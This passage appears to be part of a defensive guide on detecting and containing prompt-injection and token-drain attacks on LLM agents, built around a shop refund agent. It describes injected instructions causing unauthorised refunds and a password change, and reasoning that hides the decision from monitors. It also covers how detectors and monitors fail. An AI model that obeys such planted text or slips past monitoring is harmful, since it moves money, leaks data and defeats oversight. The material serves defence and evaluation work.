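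|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Banking and Slack | 0.74 | No reasoning mode | Not given | No reasoning mode |

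The seventh model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, obeyed in only one of 120 reruns, too few to measure V. The drop for Gemini could be due to chance. Reasoning also made the Qwen models safer but Nemotron and Gemini easier to attack, so an operator can't assume that turning it on makes a model safer.

The effect also depended on the attack's wording. In the main tests, the injected text was written to look like a message from the user. When the attack instead openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, V on the banking tasks fell only from 0.94 to 0.88, although the model reasoned for about as long. Jia, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has more to weigh if both requests seem to come from the user. This would fit the role confusion Ye and colleagues found, but the new study didn't test the explanation directly.

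To see how the decision develops, the researchers cut the reasoning off at several points and let the model continue from each one four times. On banking tasks with Qwen3-8B, V was 0.66 when the model had just read the injection. The decision formed gradually, with 78% of the outcome fixed once 30% of the reasoning was written and 87% once 70% was written. Changing the written reasoning also changed what the model did, so the reasoning influenced the action rather than just justifying it afterwards.

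These results come from one benchmark and mostly from small models. The starting points also came from runs of Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so most of the other models had to continue a history they hadn't written.

### Reading the reasoning

Jia, Liu and colleagues then tested whether other models, acting as monitors, could read the unfinished reasoning and predict if the agent would obey. They compared pairs of runs from the same starting point, one where the agent obeyed and one where it resisted. A monitor's score is the probability that it rates the run that obeyed as riskier. A check that uses only the incoming text always scores 0.5 because that text is the same in both runs.

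These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks:

| Monitor | 30% of the reasoning written | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, judging simulated next actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
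| Estimated best possible | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The weaker monitors could identify risky situations but couldn't tell early on which runs would go wrong. Such a monitor may therefore do well in an ordinary test, where ranking situations by risk can raise its score, yet fail to predict what a particular run will do. The stronger monitors did much better, using one extra model call each time they read the reasoning.

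Even their scores may overstate how well they would perform in real use. The first five monitors in the table were given the instruction the attacker had planted, which an operator normally doesn't have. A live monitor also can't tell when 30% of the reasoning is finished. On the banking tasks, the reasoning had a median length of 1,432 tokens, and the strong monitors needed 1,024 tokens to reach a score of about 0.81.

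The sixth monitor in the table was not given the planted instruction. At each check, it continues the agent's run four times from the unfinished reasoning, and GPT-5 judges the tool calls in each continuation. If a continuation lasts more than one step, it needs a safe copy of the tools, or the test would issue real refunds. On the Slack tasks, this method raised false alarms when the agent read every channel, because both the user's task and the attack required it.

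An agent's visible reasoning may not show its decision to follow an injection. In one banking run, the injection asked for a password change. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had written only that the user's request was unclear. The original run and all four continuations then changed the password. Every monitor that read the reasoning rated the run's risk near zero, while those that judged the simulated actions rated an attack almost certain.

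An alarm that goes off whenever the agent mentions a suspicious instruction would also flag many runs in which the agent goes on to ignore it. In nearly half of the banking runs where the agent resisted the injection, it still discussed the injection in its reasoning.

Some operators can't read the agent's reasoning because the provider hides it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so checking the reasoning may become less useful with newer models.

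### Where the detector should sit

For an agent that doesn't reason, a text check may have access to nearly all the available information about whether the agent will obey an injection, but the check has to finish quickly. Among the runs in which Qwen3-8B obeyed without reasoning, it started the attacker's task in the same step that it read the injection in 29% of banking runs and 66% of Slack runs. The program therefore has to hold back the next tool call until the text check finishes.

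The incoming text alone often doesn't show whether a reasoning agent will obey an injected instruction. Text checks can still find the injection and keep it away from the model, but an operator who lets suspicious text through needs another check later.

That check is most reliable just before a consequential action. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the tool calls the agent issued, they separated runs where the agent obeyed the override from runs where it resisted almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. GPT-4o did much worse because it often failed to distinguish planted calls from requested ones.

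Jia, Liu and colleagues see the lack of warning time as a disadvantage of checking this late. It matters less for the shop, because the program can delay a refund for a few seconds while the check runs. Reading the reasoning earlier makes more sense if the agent's actions are hard to delay, or if stopping sooner would save a lot of computing time.

### An action that fits the task and is still wrong

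Suppose the hidden text contains an instruction to refund $95 for the kettle, which cost $40. The customer and the order are right, and refunding the kettle is part of the task, so a check of the action against the request would probably miss the wrong amount. AgentWatcher might miss it too, since one of its rules allows any instruction that leads to an action the task needs. MELON compares payment amounts and might flag the $95 refund, but it might also flag the correct refund of $40.

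*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that tamper with the user's task, scores the task and the attack separately for each run, so it can record that the agent both finished the user's job and did what the attacker wanted. Most of its checks are fixed tests of the agent's tool calls and their arguments. The shop can test live refunds similarly by comparing each amount with the price in the order record. This would catch the $95 refund whether it came from an attack or a misread number.

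### The refund log under all four checks

In the overridden run from the section on logging, the agent looks up and refunds the kettle order at steps 2 and 3, then does the same with another customer's order, number 1240, at steps 4 and 5. Nobody has tested the four checks on such a log, but their designs suggest what would happen:

| Check | As published | Adapted to the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
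| Action against request | Probably no alarm | Alarm at step 4 |
| Masked re-run | Alarm at step 2 or 3, but also on honest refunds | Alarm at step 4 or 5 |
| AgentWatcher, on refunds only | Uncertain because of rule 13 | Alarm at step 3 or 5 |
| Reading the reasoning | No reasoning to read | Possible alarm from step 2 |

For the check against the request to work, the request must be more precise. The shop's program could look up which orders belong to the sender's address and state in the request that the task covers only those orders. Looking up order 1240 would then fall outside the task.

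The masked run would probably also look up or refund the kettle, because the customer asks for a refund. To avoid stopping legitimate runs, the program would have to ignore matches on the sender's own orders. It would then raise an alarm at step 4 if the masked run had also looked up order 1240, or at step 5 if the masked run had gone straight to the refund. The program should compare order numbers exactly, since a general similarity measure might treat refunds for two different orders as the same call.

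With the narrower rule in place of rule 13, AgentWatcher could raise an alarm at step 3, before the legitimate refund, if the text it selects includes the hidden passage. Otherwise, it could next raise one at step 5. Checking both refunds would add about 16 seconds to a 13-second run.

The agent in this log wrote only 50 tokens at each of the first five steps, barely enough for the tool call. If the shop switched to a reasoning model, a strong monitor might notice the plan for a second refund as early as step 2, but the agent might not write about the plan until step 4, or at all.

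An alarm at step 4 comes before any money has gone to the wrong person. At step 5, the program has to hold the payment until the check finishes, or the alarm will come after the $95 is gone.

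## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

Most of these detectors need a threshold. A lower one catches more attacks but also stops more honest refunds. To choose the threshold, the shop has to score its own harmless and attacked runs.

### The procedure

1. Collect harmless runs from the agent's own traffic, including awkward ones such as long complaints, real payment outages and emails about two orders.
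2. Add attacked runs of each kind that the detector should catch.
3. Split both sets in two, and set the threshold on the first part.
4. Measure detection and false positives on the second part without changing the threshold.
5. Repeat the test after every change of model or tools.

The harmless runs have to come from the agent itself because a detector can behave very differently on other text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 ready-made injection detectors on tool results. One of ProtectAI's classifiers flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

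Made-up examples are a poor substitute for real prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections. They retrained it on 419 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar made-up prompts but stayed at 31% on the prompts from public collections.

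Live traffic may already contain attacks, so someone has to read the runs that the detector flags before counting them as false alarms. Liu avoids this problem by starting from a clean test environment. A program runs a known series of tool calls, with no model involved, and saves the results. It then plants an injection in a field that a stranger could fill in, repeats the calls and compares the new results with the saved ones. Any result that has changed contains the injection. The shop could do this with a test copy of its order database, planting the injection in the delivery-note field.

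Test injections also have to sit inside a realistic email or page. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that scoring the bare instruction does not measure indirect injection. Resource-exhaustion tests need several strengths of each attack and more than one kind of filler. Zhou and colleagues used lists of numbers but note that other long content could have a similar effect, so a detector tuned to their lists might miss attacks that use other filler.

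The test also needs enough harmless runs to measure the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues set PVDetector's threshold using 100 harmless messages, which is enough for a rough 1% limit but not for a much stricter one. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the shop would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. At 200 emails a day, collecting them would take five months.

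Similar runs should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the detector can do well by recognising a task it has already seen. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, cite a study in which random splits raised a detector's ranking score by up to 25.8 points out of 100, compared with splits where no task appeared in both sets. The ranking score is the chance that the detector rates an attacked run above a harmless one.

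Changes to the agent can make a detector's test results and threshold invalid. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that learn from an agent's tool calls, and hid a growing share of the tool names. When the detectors recognised fewer than about half of the calls, those that had ranked best became the worst. The thresholds also stopped working. Retraining the detector is another reason to repeat the test. Shire and Kim trained one design five times, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

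### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 runs a day and 10 of them are attacked. A detector that catches 95% of attacks finds 9 or 10. If it also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless runs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Checking all the alarms, at five minutes each, would take about 84 hours of work a day.

In general, if a share π of runs is attacked, the share of alarms that are real is:

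π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

With 10 attacks in 100,000 runs and 95% detection, this gives:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

When attacks are rare, catching more of them barely reduces the share of alerts that are false. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate would still produce about 99 false alerts in every 100. The operator usually doesn't know π, the share of inputs that are attacks, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

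In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked out this problem for a small computer network with two break-ins and a million log records a day. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Axelsson also believed that if most alarms were false, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. The paper didn't measure this effect, but staff would probably read alarms less carefully after many false ones.

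Published tests rarely show how many of a detector's alarms would be false in real use, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that included harmless runs, between 16% and 86% of runs were attacked or abnormal, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In Abbasi and colleagues' own test, a detector with a respectable ranking score of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of runs were attacked. With Shire and Kim's best detector, 89% of alarms are real if one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% are real if one in a thousand is.

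An operator therefore can't judge from a ranking score whether a detector is usable. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking and blocking as separate questions for this reason. For blocking, the useful figure is the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate.

False alarms are more common if the detector checks every tool result instead of checking each run once. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for repeated attacks, where p is the false-positive rate per result and k is the number of results. With p = 0.1% and k = 40, that chance is 3.9%. If all 100,000 daily runs were this long, about 3,900 runs a day would have false alarms. To reduce the rate to one run in 10,000, the detector could wrongly flag only about one result in 400,000.

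Real errors aren't fully independent, so measuring the rate per run directly is better. In Liu's test on AgentDojo, where tasks had about 3.5 tool results on average, two detectors each flagged about 30% of harmless results. The formula predicts that each would interrupt just over 70% of tasks. ProtectAI's classifier interrupted 69%, but PIGuard interrupted only 60% because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks.

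### Test attacks that are too easy

A high detection rate may mean only that the test attacks resemble the detector's training data. These are some of Liu's results, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with instructions inserted:

| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
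| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |

Someone who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and its BIPIA score benefited from training on the whole emails and tables, not just the attack wording. PIGuard was also trained on most of the attacks used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, and it caught those no more often than the attacks it wasn't trained on. Horizon-Labs wasn't trained on any of the attacks, but its training data included tool results with planted instructions.

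False-positive rates were much more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than detection rates were, so a detector that flags many harmless results on one benchmark is worth ruling out early.

AgentDojo's attack templates are also fairly obvious, since they address the model directly and tell it what to do. Liu suggests that this is why Prismor, which was trained on direct injections, does well there. Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector trained and tested on AgentDojo could get a ranking score of 0.996, but the same design trained on another benchmark, AgentDrift, did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. An AI monitor trained on neither scored 0.930. However, if 2% of runs were attacked, only about one in ten alarms raised under its standard rule would be real.

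The shop should therefore include in its tests injections that read like a customer's ordinary request, and some whose goal is harmless but unrelated to the task. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated tasks, but no other method in Liu's comparison caught more than 39%.

Long contexts can also hide an injection. In Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher tests, PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 22% to 6% on AgentDojo, but only from 86% to 80% when a model summarised long government reports. The two tests also differed in their attacks and models, so length may not explain the whole gap. But many detectors can read only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, and most of those in Liu's test ignored anything beyond their limit. A tester can check for this by putting the same injection near the start, middle and end of both a short page and a long one.

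### Obeyed or merely present

Each run in an injection test needs two labels, one for whether the text contained an injection and one for whether the agent obeyed it. *PIDS-Bench* records only the first, so it counts any attack that gets past the detector as successful, even if the agent would have ignored it. Gupta and Tembey's results show that a detector can do well overall and still miss many of the attacks that work. Abbasi and colleagues count an AgentDojo run as hijacked only if the attacker achieved their goal, and score failed attacks separately.

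With a reasoning agent, the second label can change when the tester reruns the same case. In their study of when agents decide, Jia and colleagues found that two runs from the same starting point agreed in 90% to 99% of cases for most models without reasoning. With reasoning, the runs agreed in 65% to 94% of cases. In some settings, up to 21% of single runs had the less likely outcome for their case.

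If an agent obeys a certain email in 30% of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 30% chance of recording that the email works. Whichever result the tester records, a detector that correctly rates the email as moderately risky could be marked wrong. The tester would need nine runs for the majority result to match the likelier outcome with 90% probability. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Jia and colleagues estimate that 3 to 11 runs per case are enough on three of AgentDojo's four kinds of task, while another small model needed 17. Recording the share of runs in which the agent obeyed is more informative than forcing a yes or no.

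The overall attack success rate varies much less, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between repeats. A single run per case may therefore be enough to estimate how vulnerable an agent is, but not to compare two similar defences. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 4.6 points, but 14% of single-run comparisons would have shown an increase.

### Which tests measure resource consumption

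The usual agent benchmarks measure whether attacks change what an agent does, not how much it consumes. The tests that do measure consumption come from studies of particular attacks:

| Test | What it measures | Resource consumption |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whether the agent finishes the user's task and reaches the attacker's goal | No |
| InjecAgent | Attack success | No |
| WASP (web agents) | Task completion and attack success | No |
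| AgentDyn | Task completion and attack success | No |
| Test by Zhou and colleagues | Correct answers under a hostile tool | Tokens, energy, server memory and throughput |
| Test by Chen and colleagues | Task completion at rising attack strength | Tokens |
| Test by Dong and Lu | Behaviour of a deployed agent | Tokens, cost and time |

AgentDojo includes some denial-of-service attacks, but it counts an attack as successful whenever the agent doesn't complete the user's task. This means it also counts failures caused by the agent's own mistakes as successful attacks. It wouldn't count the token drain in the shop as successful, since the customer still gets his refund.

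Dong and Lu note that evaluations rarely separate resource consumption from task completion, correct answers and what the user sees on screen. An operator testing for resource exhaustion needs to record all of these for each run. Token counts alone can make a defence look better than it is. Under the heaviest persistent-context attack, Chen and colleagues' budget system saved tokens but completed fewer tasks on both DeepSeek and Qwen.

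### Attackers who adapt

Detectors do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks, so Liu calls the detection rates in the table above upper bounds. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included such attackers.

People who did not build the detector should attack it in tests, because builders tend to try the attacks they already had in mind. The testers should know how the detector works and be able to see whether each attempt raised an alarm. They should get several attempts at each case, and a case should count as missed if any attempt gets past the detector. Results should include the number of attempts, as they should for attack success rates.

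Evaluators should report a detector's worst result for any category of attack as well as its average. A detector that catches 98% of attacks in each of five categories and 40% in a sixth has an average of 88%, but an attacker who finds the sixth category will keep using it.

### Combining detectors

Two detectors can work together in two simple ways. The program can raise an alarm if either one does, which catches more attacks, or only if both do, which reduces false alarms. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless runs:

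| Rule | Detection, independent mistakes | False positives, independent mistakes | Detection, same mistakes | False positives, same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either flags the run | 99% | 2% | 90% | 1% |
| Alarm only if both flag it | 81% | 0.01% | 90% | 1% |

If both detectors fail on the same cases, running the second adds expense without improving detection. Two classifiers trained on similar data may fail on nearly the same cases. Even if their mistakes are independent, flagging a run when either detector fires raises more false alarms. With 10 attacks in 100,000 runs a day, this rule would catch about one more attack a day and raise about 1,000 more false alarms.

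Detectors can also miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless texts, which is the worst case when any one detector can raise the alarm. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a public attack challenge, reports false-positive rates of 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% for four defences on 1,000 real office emails. If the four were combined this way, their false-positive rate would be between 5.7%, if their false alarms overlapped completely, and 14.7%, if they didn't overlap at all. The paper describes its stacked defences as too prone to false alarms for real use without further calibration.

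To decide whether a second detector is worth adding, the shop can run it on the attacks that the first one missed. In Liu's results on BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of injections that tried to change the agent's answer, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. A general-purpose model acting as a judge caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second, so the two would complement each other well on these attacks. But each caught at most 20% of the injected tasks that were harmless and unrelated, so together they could catch no more than 40% of those, even if they never caught the same one.

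Detectors that use different evidence, such as a token budget and a check of who owns each order, are more likely to fail on different cases.

The shop can also use a fast detector on every run and a slower one only on the runs the first one flags. If the fast detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it would flag about 1,010 of the 100,000 runs. A monitor that takes 8.2 seconds per run would check those in 2.3 hours, compared with 228 hours for all of them. If the monitor caught 95% of the attacks passed on to it and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs, the shop would get about nine true alarms and ten false ones a day.

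The second detector's 1% false-alarm rate has to be measured on harmless runs that the first detector flagged, because these look the most like attacks. If the second detector wrongly flags 20% of them, there will be 200 false alarms a day instead of ten. The final threshold test should therefore run both detectors together on harmless runs that were not used to set either threshold.

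## What to do when an alarm goes off

When an alarm goes off, the operator may not know for a long time what caused it. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks. It recommends writing a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that people know what to do with the system in the meantime. A plan for the refund agent could have these steps:

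1. Stop further spending. Every new model call adds to the bill and gives hostile text another chance to influence the agent.
2. Hold any action that the agent has requested but the program hasn't carried out. It is much easier to hold a payment than to get it back.
3. Establish from outside records which actions took effect. The agent's own account may be wrong or incomplete.
4. Isolate the suspect content. Investigators need a copy, but no agent should read it again.
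5. Decide whether to end the run or resume it. A resumed agent has to know what it has already done, so this decision has to wait for the outside records.
6. Remove the source from pages, memory and tools. Otherwise, the next run may encounter the same text.
7. Tell the people affected. They may have losses to report or mistakes to correct.

The program should automatically stop spending and hold actions, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay. A person should confirm the attack before the shop deletes a page, drops a vendor or writes to customers, since most alarms may be false when attacks are rare. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's general guidance, also starts with a quick review to verify that an incident has occurred. It recommends ranking incidents by factors such as impact and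 how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

### Drains and overrides need a different order

In the token drain from the earlier logs, each padded call takes 42 seconds and costs 7 to 12 cents. The first step is to stop the model calls, but a minute's delay does little harm. In the override, the agent asks for the $95 refund about two seconds after looking up the second order. No person could react in time, so the program has to hold the payment. The few cents spent on further model calls hardly matter in this case.

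If the alarm goes off between two steps, the program can block the next model call and the next tool call together. If a model call is already under way, cancelling it can save the tokens that the model hasn't written yet. But cancelling a payment request halfway may leave the shop unsure whether the money has moved, so it is safer to let the request finish and record the result.

The rest of the response also differs:

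| | Token drain | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Do first | Stop model calls | Hold payments and other outside changes |
| Check next | Which tool or text caused the extra calls | Payments, saved notes, outgoing links and messages to other agents |
| End or resume | Often worth resuming without the hostile tool | Usually end the run and give the case to a person |
| Tell | The tool's vendor, and users whose work was delayed | The clerk, and anyone whose money or data was involved |

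If the alarm doesn't show which attack is under way, the shop should take the response steps in the order given for an override. A budget still limits the spending from a denial-of-service attack, but nothing limits the harm once a customer's address has leaked.

### Finding out what took effect

Deleting the agent's history doesn't undo anything the agent has done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes this point about agents that have strayed from their task, and recommends reviewing the run to see what the agent wrote to outside systems.

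For a payment, the best source is the payment service's own record. Chen and colleagues have a rule for each possible result:

| What the record shows | What the program may do |
|---|---|
| The payment didn't happen | Try again under the original permissions |
| The payment went through | Keep it and never repeat it |
| The outcome is unclear | Check further, and don't repeat the payment until the outcome is known |

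These rules were written for resource exhaustion, where a completed payment is probably one the user wanted. After an override, the shop also has to check whether anyone with authority wanted the payment. The $95 refund went through, but the shop should try to reverse it.

Other runs may have read the same text. NIST recommends looking for signs of an incident beyond the known targets, because a superficial search can let an attack continue elsewhere unnoticed. The shop could use the fingerprints in its logs to find every run that read the same page or tool description, and check the payments from those runs.

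The people affected may never have used the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes a case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. This wasn't an attack, but the gym would have had to identify that customer from its own records, because she had no reason to check the assistant's records. After the refund attack, the clerk also needs to be told about the second refund, because the agent's answer left it out.

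### Isolating the text and removing its source

The agent may already have copied the instruction from the kettle email into a summary, a message to another agent or a saved note. The program should therefore isolate everything the agent wrote after reading the email until someone has checked it. Investigators also need the original email, so the shop must exempt it from the usual deletion after a few weeks.

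Ending the run doesn't remove saved notes, which can contain instructions as well as facts, as *Zombie Agents* (2026) warns. If the shop can't tell which notes came from the hostile text, it can restore the memory from a copy made before the run, but this also deletes any harmless notes saved since then.

The shop can't delete someone else's web page, but it can block the address. It can also disconnect a vendor's tool or go back to an earlier version whose description it has checked. NIST recommends deciding in advance how long a containment measure should last, for example a few hours for an emergency workaround. A time limit makes sense for a disconnected tool because the refund desk may depend on it.

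Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automate much of this process in *AIR*. Their system detects an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery using the agent's own tools, and writes a rule to block similar incidents later. They found that rules written by a language model could be nearly as effective as rules written by developers. But it is risky to have an overridden agent repair the damage while the hostile text is still in its context. The shop could instead have a separate program reverse the refund, and test any new rule on harmless emails before using it.

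### Why an ordinary retry is dangerous

Many programs retry a failed job automatically. Each retry gives the agent the same email, the same tools and a new budget. In the earlier example, a budget of 18,000 tokens stopped the drain after 9,700 tokens, which cost about 8 cents. If the program retried the refund every minute for eight hours, it would use about 4.7 million tokens, at a cost of about $38. Every run would stay within its budget, and the customer would still have no refund.

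After an override, a retry gives the attacker another chance. If the agent obeys the hidden passage in 30% of runs, there is a 76% chance that it will obey at least once across the original run and three retries. A retry that goes well doesn't show that the email is harmless. If the original run already refunded the kettle, a retry could refund it again.

A run is safe to resume only if the agent can finish its task without the suspect content. In the token drain, the shop could replace the vendor's tool with a direct lookup in its own database. In the override, the customer's complaint and the hidden passage are in the same email, so the agent can't safely reread it. The clerk could handle the case himself, or start a new run with his own short description of the complaint.

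After blocking an action, the shop can let the agent try a safer one instead of ending the run. *AgentVisor* (2026) argues that strict blocking often makes a task fail even when the agent could have taken a safe action. Its system gives the agent a short report with the rule it broke, the reason for the block, the limits it must respect and the goal it may still pursue. The agent then gets one chance to revise the tool call, and the system carries out the revised call immediately. That seems too risky for a refund, so the shop should check the new call as strictly as the old one.

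### A recovery pool that never refills

Chen and colleagues allow an interrupted run to continue, but pay for the recovery from a separate pool. If H is the cap on all tokens the run may use, and ρ is the share set aside, then:

recovery pool = ρH

ordinary budget = H − ρH

In their tests, ρ was 10%, and they set H separately for each model and kind of task. With a cap of 400,000 tokens, for example, the run starts with 360,000 tokens for ordinary work and 40,000 for recovery. It may make at most three recovery attempts, however many subtasks get interrupted. Restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't add tokens or attempts, and a successful recovery doesn't refill the pool.

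With the pool, the run can't use more than 400,000 tokens, whereas it could use up to 1.44 million if the program gave each of three retries another 360,000. Because the pool is separate, an attacker also can't get the agent more ordinary tokens by causing interruptions.

The program reserves tokens for each recovery call as it does for ordinary calls, so 40,000 tokens don't go very far. Suppose the agent resumes with a context of 6,000 tokens, writes 500 at each step and gets 1,000 back from a tool. The program reserves 16,000 tokens for each answer, about the limit used for Qwen:

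| Call | Pool before the call | Input | Reservation | Actually used | Pool after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 | 6,500 | 33,500 |
| 2 | 33,500 | 7,500 | 23,500 | 8,000 | 25,500 |
| 3 | 25,500 | 9,000 | 25,000 | 9,500 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 10,500 | 26,500 | Call not made | 16,000 |

The recovery ends after three calls, with 16,000 tokens unused. If the limit were 32,000 tokens per answer, as it is for DeepSeek, the program could make only one call. An operator who copies the 10% share should therefore check how many calls it allows.

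Before the program attempts a recovery, it must have evidence of the failure from a source other than the agent, settle the costs of earlier calls, and check the outside records. It then builds a new context from verified facts and confirmed results, leaving out the isolated content. If the same failure keeps happening, the program needs new evidence that a retry is safe. If a tool's description doesn't match the approved one, the program ends the run without attempting recovery.

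### How well recovery works

Chen and colleagues tested recovery on Qwen and averaged the results over all four strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Subtasks completed after entering recovery | Recovery tokens used | Whole tasks completed with recovery | Whole tasks completed without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool result | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
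| False errors | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

The rates of 77%, 81% and 59% leave out interrupted subtasks that the program didn't allow into recovery. A task can also still end incorrectly after one of its subtasks is recovered. The whole-task results are more useful to an operator, and they show a large benefit, with 24 to 41 more tasks completed in every hundred.

A hard stop can also do a lot of harm. Under the persistent-context attack, the agent with budgets but no recovery completed only 21% of its tasks on average, while the undefended agent completed 57% even with the attack at full strength.

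The tests may make recovery look easier than it is. The researchers inserted at most one oversized result per task, so the attack was already over when the agent resumed. A hostile vendor could send another during recovery. The false errors were also simpler than real ones could be. The program blocked each affected call before it reached the tool, so the tests don't show what happens when a payment goes through but the tool reports a failure.

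The overall share of the recovery pool used stayed below 40%, so the pool seems large enough on average. But that average includes runs that needed no recovery, and some runs could have emptied their pools.

### When the detector fails or takes too long

If a detector crashes or doesn't answer in time, the program has to let the agent continue unchecked or stop it. Engineers call these choices failing open and failing closed. The better choice depends on what the agent can do:

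| | Agent that only reads | Agent that moves money |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of continuing | A wrong answer, or a leak if it can reach private data and send it out | A payment that the operator may not get back |
| Cost of stopping | The user waits or looks up the answer himself | Customers wait, or staff make payments by hand |
| Reasonable default | Continue within the budget, block outgoing links and mark the answer as unchecked | Hold payments for a person, but allow safe lookups |

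An agent that searches public product manuals can usually continue after an alarm, because it has no private data to leak. One that searches company email needs more caution even if it can't change anything, because it can still leak what it reads, as EchoLeak showed.

The program shouldn't assume that detector failures are random. According to *From Shield to Target* (2026), the inspected content can slow down a detector that reasons at length, so letting runs pass by default when the detector fails is unsafe.

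Suppose attackers target 10 of 100,000 runs a day, and the detector times out on 5 of the attacked runs and 100 harmless ones. Attacks then make up almost 5% of the runs that time out, compared with 0.01% of all runs. If the program stops these 105 runs and an employee spends five minutes on each, the work takes nearly nine hours. If the program lets them continue and each attack causes one refund, the operator loses at most $500 under the $100 limit.

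Stopping runs is the safer default for payments, even though letting them continue might look cheaper on those figures. An attacker who finds that slow checks let refunds through will send more emails like that, and an agent that can pay $10,000 at a time could lose far more in a single run.

However, an attacker could use this default to shut down the refund desk. To limit the damage, the program should give each check a fixed time limit and hold only the affected run. Other customers' refunds can continue as long as their checks finish. If the whole detector is down, the clerk can approve refunds himself, but he needs to see the order record, not just the agent's explanation.

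### What official guidance covers

The most direct official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released it on 1 May, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026).

The guidance recommends that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default, which supports holding payments when a detector fails. It also recommends keeping some functions available after a partial failure, so the refund agent could still look up orders. Other recommendations include cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly and keeping a way to return to an earlier, trusted version. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before the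 agent acts on it, which also protects the evidence after an attack.

The guidance advises operators to develop and test incident response procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from attacks on an agent. It doesn't set out the steps or explain how a denial-of-service attack differs from an instruction override.

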